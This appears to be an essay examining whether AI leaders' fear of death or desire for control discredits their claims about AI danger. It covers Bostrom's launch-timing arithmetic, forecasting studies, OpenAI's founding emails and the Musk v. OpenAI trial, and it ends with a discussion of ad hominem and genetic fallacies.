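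## The view that fear of death shapes what leaders say about AI

Money does not fully explain why someone would keep building a machine that he thinks may kill him, because he could not spend the money if he died. Some critics think the fear of death is a stronger motive. In their view, leaders of the AI industry hope superintelligence will cure ageing or let them copy their minds into computers. Someone with that hope believes he is certain to die within a few decades without superintelligence, so he may accept a risk of catastrophe that other people would refuse.

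The science writer Adam Becker describes technology leaders' hope of escaping death in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to the summary in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech billionaires are making a risky bet with humanity’s future*, Altman, Musk, Bezos and others have different aims but share a vision that includes merging with a superintelligence to become immortal, or nearly so. Becker attributes the vision partly to "a quasi-religious obsession with transcending our physical and biological limits".

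The philosopher Émile Torres also compares the outlook to a religion. Torres's Truthdig article *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* describes a widespread belief in Silicon Valley that digital beings will soon replace biological ones, and that people who upload their minds may become gods. Some welcome the replacement. Google's co-founder Larry Page considers digital life a desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should not resist if AI displaces them. Torres treats these views as one creed, but only the hope of uploading has much to do with fear of death. People who are content for machines to succeed humanity do not seem especially afraid of dying, unless they expect to upload their own minds.

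A New York columnist applied the idea to the warnings of September 2026, in an article that La Nación published in Argentina as *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*. The columnist asked why AI's makers keep developing it if it can destroy human life. They usually answer that somebody will build it anyway, so responsible people should get there first. The columnist found this reasonable but incomplete, because it leaves out the leaders' dreams of escaping death, the Earth or an ordinary life, and argued that these men cannot tolerate the risk of remaining finite.

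### What leaders have said and done about death

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook, fits the description best. In a 2009 essay he declared himself against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". He said in 2014 that he was taking human growth hormone in the hope of living to 120. His venture fund backed Halcyon Molecular, which aimed to defeat ageing and went bankrupt in 2012. He has also arranged for a company to freeze his body when he dies (Mollman, 2023, *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he’s signed up to be cryogenically preserved*). He does not expect the procedure to work and calls it "an ideological statement".

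In 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. According to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Authoritarianism*, Thiel hesitated and said "I don't know" before agreeing that he would. La Nación reports that he then spoke of the ideal of transforming the natural body into an immortal one. Both articles are hostile to him. His hesitation is weak evidence that he doesn't mind human extinction, but his wish for an immortal body is much better documented.

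In 2018, Altman was one of 25 people on the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve brains so that later technology could digitise them. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he told MIT Technology Review. Joining the list required only a refundable $10,000 deposit, a small commitment for a wealthy investor. His $180 million investment in Retro Biosciences is a more serious commitment, but the company aims to add ten years to healthy life, which many people would like without hoping to live forever.

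Amodei's reasons are more personal. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, when Amodei was a graduate student in physics, and he turned to biology partly because of it. Alex Kantrowitz wrote in a 2025 profile for the newsletter Big Technology that the disease had killed half its patients, but within about four years a new treatment allowed doctors to cure it 95% of the time. Amodei told him that he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, because he knows what a few years' delay can mean. In his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei suggested that AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

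The New Indian Express' *Chasing immortality* therefore groups Amodei with Musk and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson as "immortalists". But Amodei was talking about grief and patients who might have lived. He could want cures sooner for other people's sake without being unusually afraid for himself, although either feeling would give him a reason to hurry. Musk fits the label even less well. He told an interviewer in 2022 that he was not afraid of dying, and that very long lives would be bad for society because most people never change their minds. His planned Mars settlement is meant to preserve the species, and he could not expect it to lengthen his own life much.

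A promise of medical progress is, by itself, weak evidence that the person making it fears death. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. He may have been thinking of his own death, but such a promise also appeals to investors, and someone with no stake in AI could want it to come true.

### Which way the motive would bend each claim

Fear of death could affect a leader's beliefs, just as a patient might persuade himself that an unproven drug will work. A leader who badly wants AI to save him would like to think that superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime and that it will be safe. This wishful thinking would lead him to predict an early arrival and give a low estimate of the danger, whether or not he was aware of it.

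The fear could instead change the risks he is willing to take without changing his beliefs. A patient may know that an operation kills one person in five and have it anyway, because he is dying. Similarly, a leader could sincerely warn that AI might kill everyone and continue to build it. The columnist seems to have this second effect in mind, since the article also lists the leaders' refuges: Zuckerberg's compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, Thiel's recent move to Argentina, and the bunker that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever reportedly told staff they would build before releasing human-level AI. People who had convinced themselves that AI wasn't dangerous would have less reason to build a bunker, though they might also want one in case of nuclear war.

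A rival version of the view holds that leaders warn about AI because they fear death. In its simple form, people who fear dying have an obvious reason to fear a machine that may kill them. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, gas masks and land in Big Sur in case of disasters such as an engineered virus or an attack by AI. In the more elaborate form, people who cannot face their own death project it onto the species and come to believe that everyone is about to die.

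That idea has a respectable history in literary criticism. In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), Frank Kermode argued that people are born and die in the middle of history, and imagine an end of the world to give the whole a shape. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* finds the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular stories about AI: upheaval followed by a paradise without death. But a story can have a religious shape even if it didn't come from the storyteller's fear of death, and the resemblance is not evidence either way about how dangerous AI is.

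The three effects would bend a leader's claims in different directions.

| Subject of the claim | Wishful belief that AI will cure death | Willingness to gamble on a cure | Death projected onto the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| When superintelligence will arrive | Soon enough to save the speaker | No change | Soon |
| How dangerous it is | Not very | No change | Extremely |
| What to do about it | Build it quickly | Build it quickly, despite the danger | Slow down or stop |

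Thiel's forecast for AI is modest for someone who hopes to be rescued from death and should therefore be the best example of wishful belief. He told Douthat that AI was probably about as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s, and that it might not be enough to end the stagnation he complains of. His politics fit the view better. In lectures in 2025, according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, he named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who campaigns against building superintelligence, among the "legionnaires of the antichrist" who want governments to stop science.

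Yudkowsky's position is hard to square with the view that hatred of death makes people rush to build AI. He has written for decades that death is an evil that technology should abolish, and he has arranged to be frozen when he dies. He expects that a superintelligence that cared about people could cure ageing. Yet he wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, because he is convinced that one built with present methods would kill everyone. Thiel shares his hope that technology will defeat death but disagrees with him about the danger and the remedy, so something else must explain their disagreement.

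Amodei gives an early date and a high estimate of danger, and he proposes slowing down. A willingness to gamble would help explain why he builds AI and rejects a full pause, but not why he asked in September for limits on the pace. Projected dread might explain his warnings, but founding an AI company would be an odd response to it. A critic who can switch between these explanations can account for anything Amodei says, so nothing he says is evidence that fear of death is behind it.

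The view therefore explains leaders' haste better than their warnings. It also explains less about leaders who reassure the public. Huang dismisses the danger and wants to go as fast as possible, as a wishful thinker would. But critics who write about the fear of death seldom mention him, and his interest in selling chips would be enough to explain his position.

### Whether forecasters expect AI just in time

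One version of the wishful-thinking claim is precise enough to test. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that many of her colleagues hoped to upload their minds. She collected public forecasts of when this would become possible and found that the dates tended to fall around the forecaster's seventieth birthday. The journalist Joel Garreau later made a similar observation, and in 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the "Maes-Garreau law". Under this law, people predict that the technology they long for will arrive at about the latest date when they could still be alive.

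Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, fits the law well. He was born in 1948 and has long predicted human-level AI for 2029, the year he turns 81. But one example chosen after the fact doesn't show that forecasters in general fit the law.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined this law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 predictions about AI that researchers had gathered from books, articles and interviews since 1950, and kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They converted ranges and vague descriptions to a single median date. They then estimated when each forecaster whose age they could establish could expect to die, and compared that year with the one the forecaster had predicted for AI. If the law held, most of the differences would be close to zero.

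The forecasts did not cluster around the forecasters' expected deaths. Only 12 of them, or 22%, fell within five years of that date. A much clearer pattern was that over a third of all the forecasters predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years from when they spoke. Experts and amateurs gave similar answers. People of very different ages seem to have been comfortable with a forecast of about two decades because it was near enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to check soon.

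This is good evidence against the law as Kelly stated it, but the test has limits. The percentages imply that Armstrong and Sotala had usable ages for only about 55 forecasts, and the collection was drawn from whatever forecasts people had published. A forecaster who wanted AI to save him would also be happy with a date long before his death, so forecasts could be wishful without clustering. Under a looser version of the law, older people would give shorter forecasts because they have less time. The research group AI Impacts found almost no relation in the same collection between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

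Today's leaders also predict dates well before the end of their expected lifetimes. Altman wrote in 2024, at the age of 39, that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Amodei, who was born in 1983, thinks what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre could be only a few years away. Even if AI arrived three decades later than they predict, both men could still be alive to benefit. The rapid progress of the systems they sell is a more ordinary reason for them to predict early dates, and outsiders with no known interest in immortality have shortened their forecasts too.

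### Reminders of death in the laboratory

Critics who trace belief in AI to the fear of death can draw on a large body of psychology. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that much of human culture exists to shield people from the knowledge that they will die. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed his argument into terror management theory in the 1980s. They proposed that people control their terror of death by holding to a worldview that promises them some kind of immortality, literally, as in a religion, or symbolically, through a nation or a body of work that will outlast them. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend their worldview more fiercely. If the theory is right, faith in AI could ease an engineer's fear of death in the same way that faith in heaven eases a believer's.

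In a typical experiment, some participants write about what will happen to them when they die, while others write about a neutral subject such as watching television. They all then read one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it, and rate both authors. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will prefer the patriotic author by a wider margin. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments of this general kind and found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and the response, which is large by the standards of social psychology. But journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so an average of published experiments can overstate an effect.

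Richard Klein and colleagues organised a stricter test, Many Labs 4, in which laboratories across the United States repeated an experiment that Greenberg and his colleagues had published in 1994. The organisers fixed the analysis in advance. To test whether expert advice improves a replication, some laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had helped to design, and others worked one out from the published article. The final report of 2022 covers 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions. Writing about death had no detectable effect on how people rated the authors under either procedure, so the study could not show whether expert advice helps.

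Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, had already replied to the first version of the report in 2020. They pointed out that Klein's team had included laboratories with fewer than the 40 participants per condition that the plan required. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the predicted effect in the version of the procedure that the original researchers had advised on. Their complaint about the plan was fair, and the final report has fewer laboratories than the first. But an effect that emerges in one part of the data after a particular exclusion is fragile. Julia Haaf and colleagues reanalysed the results under many combinations of exclusions and statistical assumptions, and most combinations favoured no effect. Their estimates of its size ran from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations, too small for most of the older experiments to have detected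 reliably.

Many Labs 4 tested only one experiment from a large literature, mostly on American students, and writing about death for a few minutes does little to reproduce the experience of watching a parent die. People may well form beliefs to protect themselves from the fear of death in ways that no laboratory has captured. Still, a critic who says that psychologists have proved this about technology leaders is relying on an effect that failed its most careful test. The case is stronger for men like Thiel, who says openly that he is fighting death, because it doesn't depend on a theory of unconscious terror.

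### Fear of death as an argument

People can also argue openly from the wish to avoid death. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the welfare of people now alive matters. The paper is unexpected from Bostrom, because his earlier work on existential risk emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and Thiel had just named him among the enemies of science. He compares humanity, in which about 170,000 people die every day, to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation may kill the patient at once, but he will die anyway without it.

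His first calculation is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of further life. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Writing x for the probability of that disaster, launching gives people more expected years of life when

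(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch would add only 20 years to the present 40, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

Few people expect the only choice to be launching now or never, so Bostrom next considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that the risk of disaster is 20% today and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's delay then cuts the risk to 18%, which saves two people in a hundred from dying in the disaster. But if people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 in a hundred die of other causes during that year. Four-fifths of them, or two in a hundred, would have survived a launch at the start of the year and lived for centuries. The gain and the loss almost cancel out. As the risk falls, each further year of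 safety work removes less of it, so waiting soon stops being worthwhile. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give 8.1 months as the best delay in this case, by which time the risk has fallen only to between 18% and 19%.

Bostrom then accounts for the fact that many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay in the same example rises to 2.6 years. A higher starting risk also lengthens the delay, to 9.4 years if the risk is 50% and there is no discounting. He suggests that the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study.

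An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that even humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Critics accuse the leaders of accepting more risk for this selfish reason. Bostrom's arithmetic also implies that people should be more impatient to launch as they age. In his example, with a 20% risk and no discounting, someone with 20 years left would want to launch at once, while someone with 60 years left would prefer to wait about four years.

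Prominent figures in the dispute do not divide by age in that way. Hinton, born in 1947, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Altman and Amodei are more than 35 years younger and have kept building. A handful of famous people is hardly a sample, and running companies may also influence Altman and Amodei in a way that doesn't apply to Hinton. But if a wish to be saved in time were the main influence on what people say about AI, one would expect at least some sign of it in their ages.

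The main objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit and others argued on the forum LessWrong that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A calculation that counts only years of life treats human extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that he was working out the consequences of one moral perspective and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments in practice care far more about living citizens than about people in the distant future.

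The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström adds in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom does not mention consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but the head of an AI company who launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse if asked. Häggström would require agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He is 58 and writes that he worries about whether he will reach 65, so he has as much reason as most people to want a cure for ageing. But he finds the willingness to take such risks abhorrent.

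If a leader defended his haste with Bostrom's argument, listeners could ask where the 1,400 years came from, whether safety research really removes a tenth of the risk each year, and who had agreed to the gamble. They would not need to decide how afraid of death he was, and his fear would not make the arithmetic wrong. Amodei comes close to such a defence when he speaks of patients who die waiting for a cure. Häggström fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei to go faster, but he does not think fear of death drives Amodei and suspects that his motives are glory and ambition.

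## The view that leaders want control of the technology

Häggström suspects Amodei of ambition, which could include a wish to control the most powerful technology anyone has built. Critics who think the leaders of AI companies have this wish point to the reason those leaders usually give for building AI, which is that somebody will build it anyway and responsible people should do it first. A leader who gives this reason counts himself among the responsible people, so he is arguing for his own power.

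James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues for this view in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He thinks that AI executives have cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". In his account, warning of extinction makes them look indispensable, and claiming a unique responsibility for preventing it helps them avoid democratic oversight. He particularly emphasizes their claim that superintelligence is inevitable, because people who accept that claim stop asking whether anyone should build it. He writes that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us".

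O'Sullivan doesn't separate power from money, and says at one point that it is all about profit. He also regards superintelligence as speculation. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, makes a similar complaint about power but calls the technology extremely dangerous. Torres objects that companies deploy it without the people's consent while professing respect for democracy. Since the two critics disagree about the danger, their shared complaint cannot depend on whether the danger is real.

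### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

O'Sullivan infers what leaders want mostly from their public statements. The evidence about OpenAI's founders is better, because Musk's lawsuit made their private correspondence public and OpenAI published more of it in response. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from both sources. The collection is far from complete, because each side released what helped its own case, but the founders wrote the messages years before the lawsuit and so were not trying to influence it.

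On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires should govern it. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious how to do that, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

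The reasoning that O'Sullivan attacks was therefore complete before OpenAI existed. Altman used it in a private email, which suggests he believed it, though he was also pitching to a possible backer. He was already thinking about presentation too, since he advised waiting until the laboratory was under way before he released a letter on regulation.

OpenAI's founders promised the public that they would spread AI widely, but they soon saw its danger as a reason to keep some of it to themselves. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that sharing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as the technology got closer, although openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup." Musk was most afraid of DeepMind, the Google laboratory that Hassabis runs. In February he wrote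 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

### The quarrel of 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donors were likely to fund, and began to plan a for-profit company. They then had to decide who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever would not agree to any one person having absolute control of AGI. They seemed willing to let Musk have nearly full control for two or three years if he put in enough hours. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

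Musk nevertheless kept negotiating, and Brockman understood him to be fairly immovable on owning between 50% and 60% of the shares. On 13 September Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would have the right to appoint four directors, giving him a majority over Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who would hold three seats. As the board grew to 16, his share of the votes would fall to a quarter. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked any appointment and preserved his majority.

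A week later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They told Musk the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that fear, and for the same reason they thought they shouldn't build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose.

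They were no surer of Altman. They could not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, because his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They also criticised themselves, writing that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

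Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In early 2018 Musk argued that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and that joining Tesla, his car company, was its only hope. The others declined, and he left the board that February. OpenAI said at the time that he was avoiding a conflict of interest with Tesla, but Fortune (2023) later described a power struggle.

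OpenAI's account of the quarrel became harsher over time. In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that Musk had wanted a majority of the shares, "initial board control" and the chief executive's post, and that he withheld money in the middle of the talks. By December, OpenAI (2024) was writing in a timeline that he had wanted "absolute control". Musk's email supports the earlier wording, although his veto over new directors makes the later wording understandable.

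These messages are equally hard to reconcile with the theory that the founders invented the danger for the public and the idea that they cared only about safety. The founders discussed the danger in private, and it influenced who they wanted to beat and how much they meant to publish. But they also used it to argue against each other and their rivals. Altman cited it as a reason to keep AGI from Google, Musk to keep it from DeepMind, and Sutskever and Brockman to keep it from Musk. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and in the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

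The founders' emails suggest that their fear of AI's misuse and their desire to control it strengthened each other. The more powerful someone believes a technology will be, the more he has to fear from the wrong owner and to gain from owning it himself. Critics and defenders of these men often argue as though a leader could have only one of these motives.

### The trial of Musk v. OpenAI

The founders' quarrel reached a federal court in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by turning it into a business without his knowledge. He asked the court to remove both men and to award more than $100 billion in damages to OpenAI's nonprofit arm instead of to himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). That makes simple greed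 an unlikely explanation, but he had a rival company by then, and the removal of OpenAI's leaders would have helped it.

OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed in the early years that the laboratory would probably need a for-profit arm. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the case also revealed text messages in which Musk and Zuckerberg, both competitors of OpenAI, were apparently conspiring against it. This casts doubt on Musk's claim to have acted for the charity. But in 2017 he had objected that he might be "a fool" providing free funding for other people's start-up, and he had some grounds for this. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* reproduces Brockman's private notes, which record the conclusion of a breakfast with Sutskever that "we truly want the b-corp" (a type of for-profit company with a public purpose).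 OpenAI comments that the two men would have stayed with the nonprofit if it could have raised enough money, and that Musk's staff knew their preference.

Much of the testimony concerned Altman's honesty. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the board that dismissed him in 2023, told the court there had been concerns about his truthfulness. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described him as someone who said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, Altman said "I believe so" when asked whether he was honest, then changed his answer to yes after Musk's lawyer challenged him. In an October 2025 deposition for the same lawsuit, Sutskever had confirmed writing a memo for the directors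 that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

Musk's lawyers also brought up an investigation that The New Yorker had published that April, with a title about whether Altman could be trusted with the future. The magazine's reporting also covers his colleagues, and Alexander quotes its account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired in 2017 to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley remembers Brockman returning repeatedly to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Hedley was recalling events from about nine years earlier, and only months after those events Brockman told Musk that winning wouldn't matter if everyone died. Brockman may well have meant both, since someone convinced that the wrong winner would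 be a disaster has good reason to ask how to win.

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. Both sides then claimed more than the court had decided. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said that the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. But a jury can find a claim late whatever the claimant's motive was. Musk, who said he would appeal, was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he also said that Altman and Brockman had beyond question enriched themselves by stealing a charity. The judge had made clear that she did not want a debate over the dangers of AI, so the trial provides no evidence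 on whether those dangers are real.

### Why a worried person might want control

A defender of these leaders can accept everything in the emails and still deny that it discredits them. The defender could argue that if a powerful AI is coming and could do enormous harm under careless control, a person who believes he would be careful has a duty to seek control of it. Most people wouldn't think worse of a doctor who wanted charge of a dangerous drug because she feared what others would do with it. On this defence, Altman's wish to overtake Google and Musk's wish for initial control are what we should expect from people who believed their own warnings.

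The defence needs three assumptions: that nobody can stop the technology, that this leader really is more careful than his rivals, and that his joining the race doesn't make everyone else more reckless. An invented example shows how much depends on the last of these. Suppose that a rival working alone has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and that a more careful newcomer would have only a 10% chance. If the newcomer enters the race, both may hurry, and each one's risk may rise by five percentage points. If they are equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is then

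½ × 25% + ½ × 15% = 20%

which is exactly what it was before. With any more haste than that, the newcomer has increased the danger even though he is the more careful of the two.

A leader is least able to judge fairly when the question is whether he is more careful than his rivals. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he did not trust Google. Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues to found Anthropic, after what Alexander describes as years of conflict between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction. Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence, and Musk left to build his own company. All of them could be more careful than Google, but at most one can be the most careful of the group. Each departure also added a competitor to a race the founder had said he feared.

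An outsider can't measure how careful a leader would be with a machine that doesn't exist yet. But a leader who wants control only for safety should be willing to hand it to someone at least as careful, and to let others take it away if he proves careless. In July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a plan for OpenAI to go from a nonprofit to a for-profit and finally to a government project, with question marks in place of a date for the last step. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, like-minded project that came close to AGI before it did. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic.

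### Whether leaders accept limits on their power

OpenAI's founders did try to limit their own power. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, with Altman as chief executive, the nonprofit's board kept control of it. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and a month later he told an interviewer, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

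OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it conflicts with the interests of capital.

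The events support a narrower conclusion. The board barely explained itself, so employees who believed in the mission could reasonably have thought that the directors were endangering it. Employees also had money at stake, because they were due to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal blamed a breakdown in trust and found no dispute over product safety, so no one learned whether Altman would obey a board that told him to stop for safety reasons. But the board could not make his removal last even though it had the legal power to remove him, mainly because staff and money would have followed him. The complaints about his candour also matter, since directors can hardly supervise a chief executive who keeps things from them.

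Public officials, whom OpenAI's leaders could not dismiss, have since had more success in keeping a limit on the company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business later became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls it and received a stake then worth $130 billion.

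Anthropic's governance limits its investors' control more than its founders'. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that carry no right to profits but let it elect a majority of the directors. In ordinary shareholder votes, however, the founders jointly vote a single Class F share that counts for 50.1% of the total, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company for as long as the share lasts, and he thinks it will expire only well after the date when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. The founders can overrule the trust with the support of employees, who receive special votes roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The trust will take charge only when enough of the founders have left. Mowshowitz regards it as a body for good corporate governance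 with no particular focus on AI safety.

A founder who fears that shareholders will push the company to go faster has a good reason to choose this design. Google and Amazon, two of the company's largest investors, hold shares without votes, and no buyer on the stock market can outvote the founders. The design is also safer than what Musk wanted in 2017, because several people share the power. But it offers little protection if the founders become reckless themselves or agree with each other too readily. Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that his good intentions were no substitute for a structure in which he could not become a dictator. Their objection also applies to a small group, though with less force. The outside evaluators whom Amodei proposed in September would tell the public more about what the founders were doing, but could not outvote the founders.

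### Which claims a wish for control affects

Altman's wish to control AI gives listeners some reason for caution when he says it is dangerous, because a greater danger strengthens the case for having someone guard the technology. But the effect is limited, since a sufficiently frightening warning is also an argument for taking the technology away from him. A government that believed Hubinger's 10% estimate might nationalise the laboratories or shut them down.

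A founder also doesn't need to warn the public about AI to gain control. Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through special shares, and he already held a majority when he dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2016. If founders who reassure the public are as unwilling to give up their votes as founders who warn it, the wish for control can't explain why some of them warn.

That wish has a much stronger effect on claims about who should build AI, such as the claim that a particular company is more responsible than its competitors, that it would be pointless for that company to slow down alone, or that its leaders should help set the pace for everyone. Each of these claims depends on a comparison between the speaker and others. The speaker also knows things about his own company that listeners cannot check, and he would lose his position if they judged against him. The founders of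 OpenAI understood this about one another in 2017. Sutskever and Brockman accepted Musk's view that AGI was dangerous, but refused to let him judge whether he could be trusted with it.

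## The view that motives are irrelevant to whether a claim is true

The danger that Sutskever and Brockman feared did not depend on what Musk wanted. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think most arguments about technology leaders' motives should end with that observation. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they answer readers who suspect that warnings of the danger are a sales pitch.

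Proponents of this view accept that chief executives may talk about danger to create hype, or to look like the "good guys" to worried researchers and lawmakers. But they argue that neither motive would affect how a machine smarter than people behaves. They therefore urge readers to ask about the technology instead, for example whether anyone can build an AI that would stay friendly after it surpassed human intelligence.

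The logic of this view is hard to fault. Anthropic benefits in some ways if people believe that AI is dangerous, and Nvidia benefits if they believe it isn't. If a speaker's interest were enough to refute a claim, both beliefs would be false, which is impossible. A speaker's interests can also change while the technology stays the same. If Amodei gave away his shares tomorrow, the reasoning in his September essay would be no better or worse.

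### Three mistaken arguments

A circumstantial ad hominem is an argument against a claim that points to the speaker's interests or situation. For example, someone might argue that Huang must be wrong to deny that the world is at risk of ending in 2030 because he sells chips. This argument fails because he would have the same chips to sell if he were right. The philosopher Douglas Walton pointed out that such arguments can be sound when their conclusion is more modest. A lawyer who shows that a witness has lied before may fairly ask the jury not to rely on his word, but she hasn't shown that he is lying now.

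The genetic fallacy is judging whether a belief is true by its origin. A reader who decided that AI must be harmless because stories about it resemble religious apocalypses would commit this fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because experimental evidence supports it, regardless of how Kekulé thought of it.

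C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" in 1941 for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him into error. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, whose mother dismisses his father's correct statement about triangles by telling him that he only says so because he is a man. Lewis gave the example of someone who does his accounts and believes that he has a lot of money in the bank. Studying his psychology will not show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to check the sums first, and psychology has an error to explain only if they are wrong.

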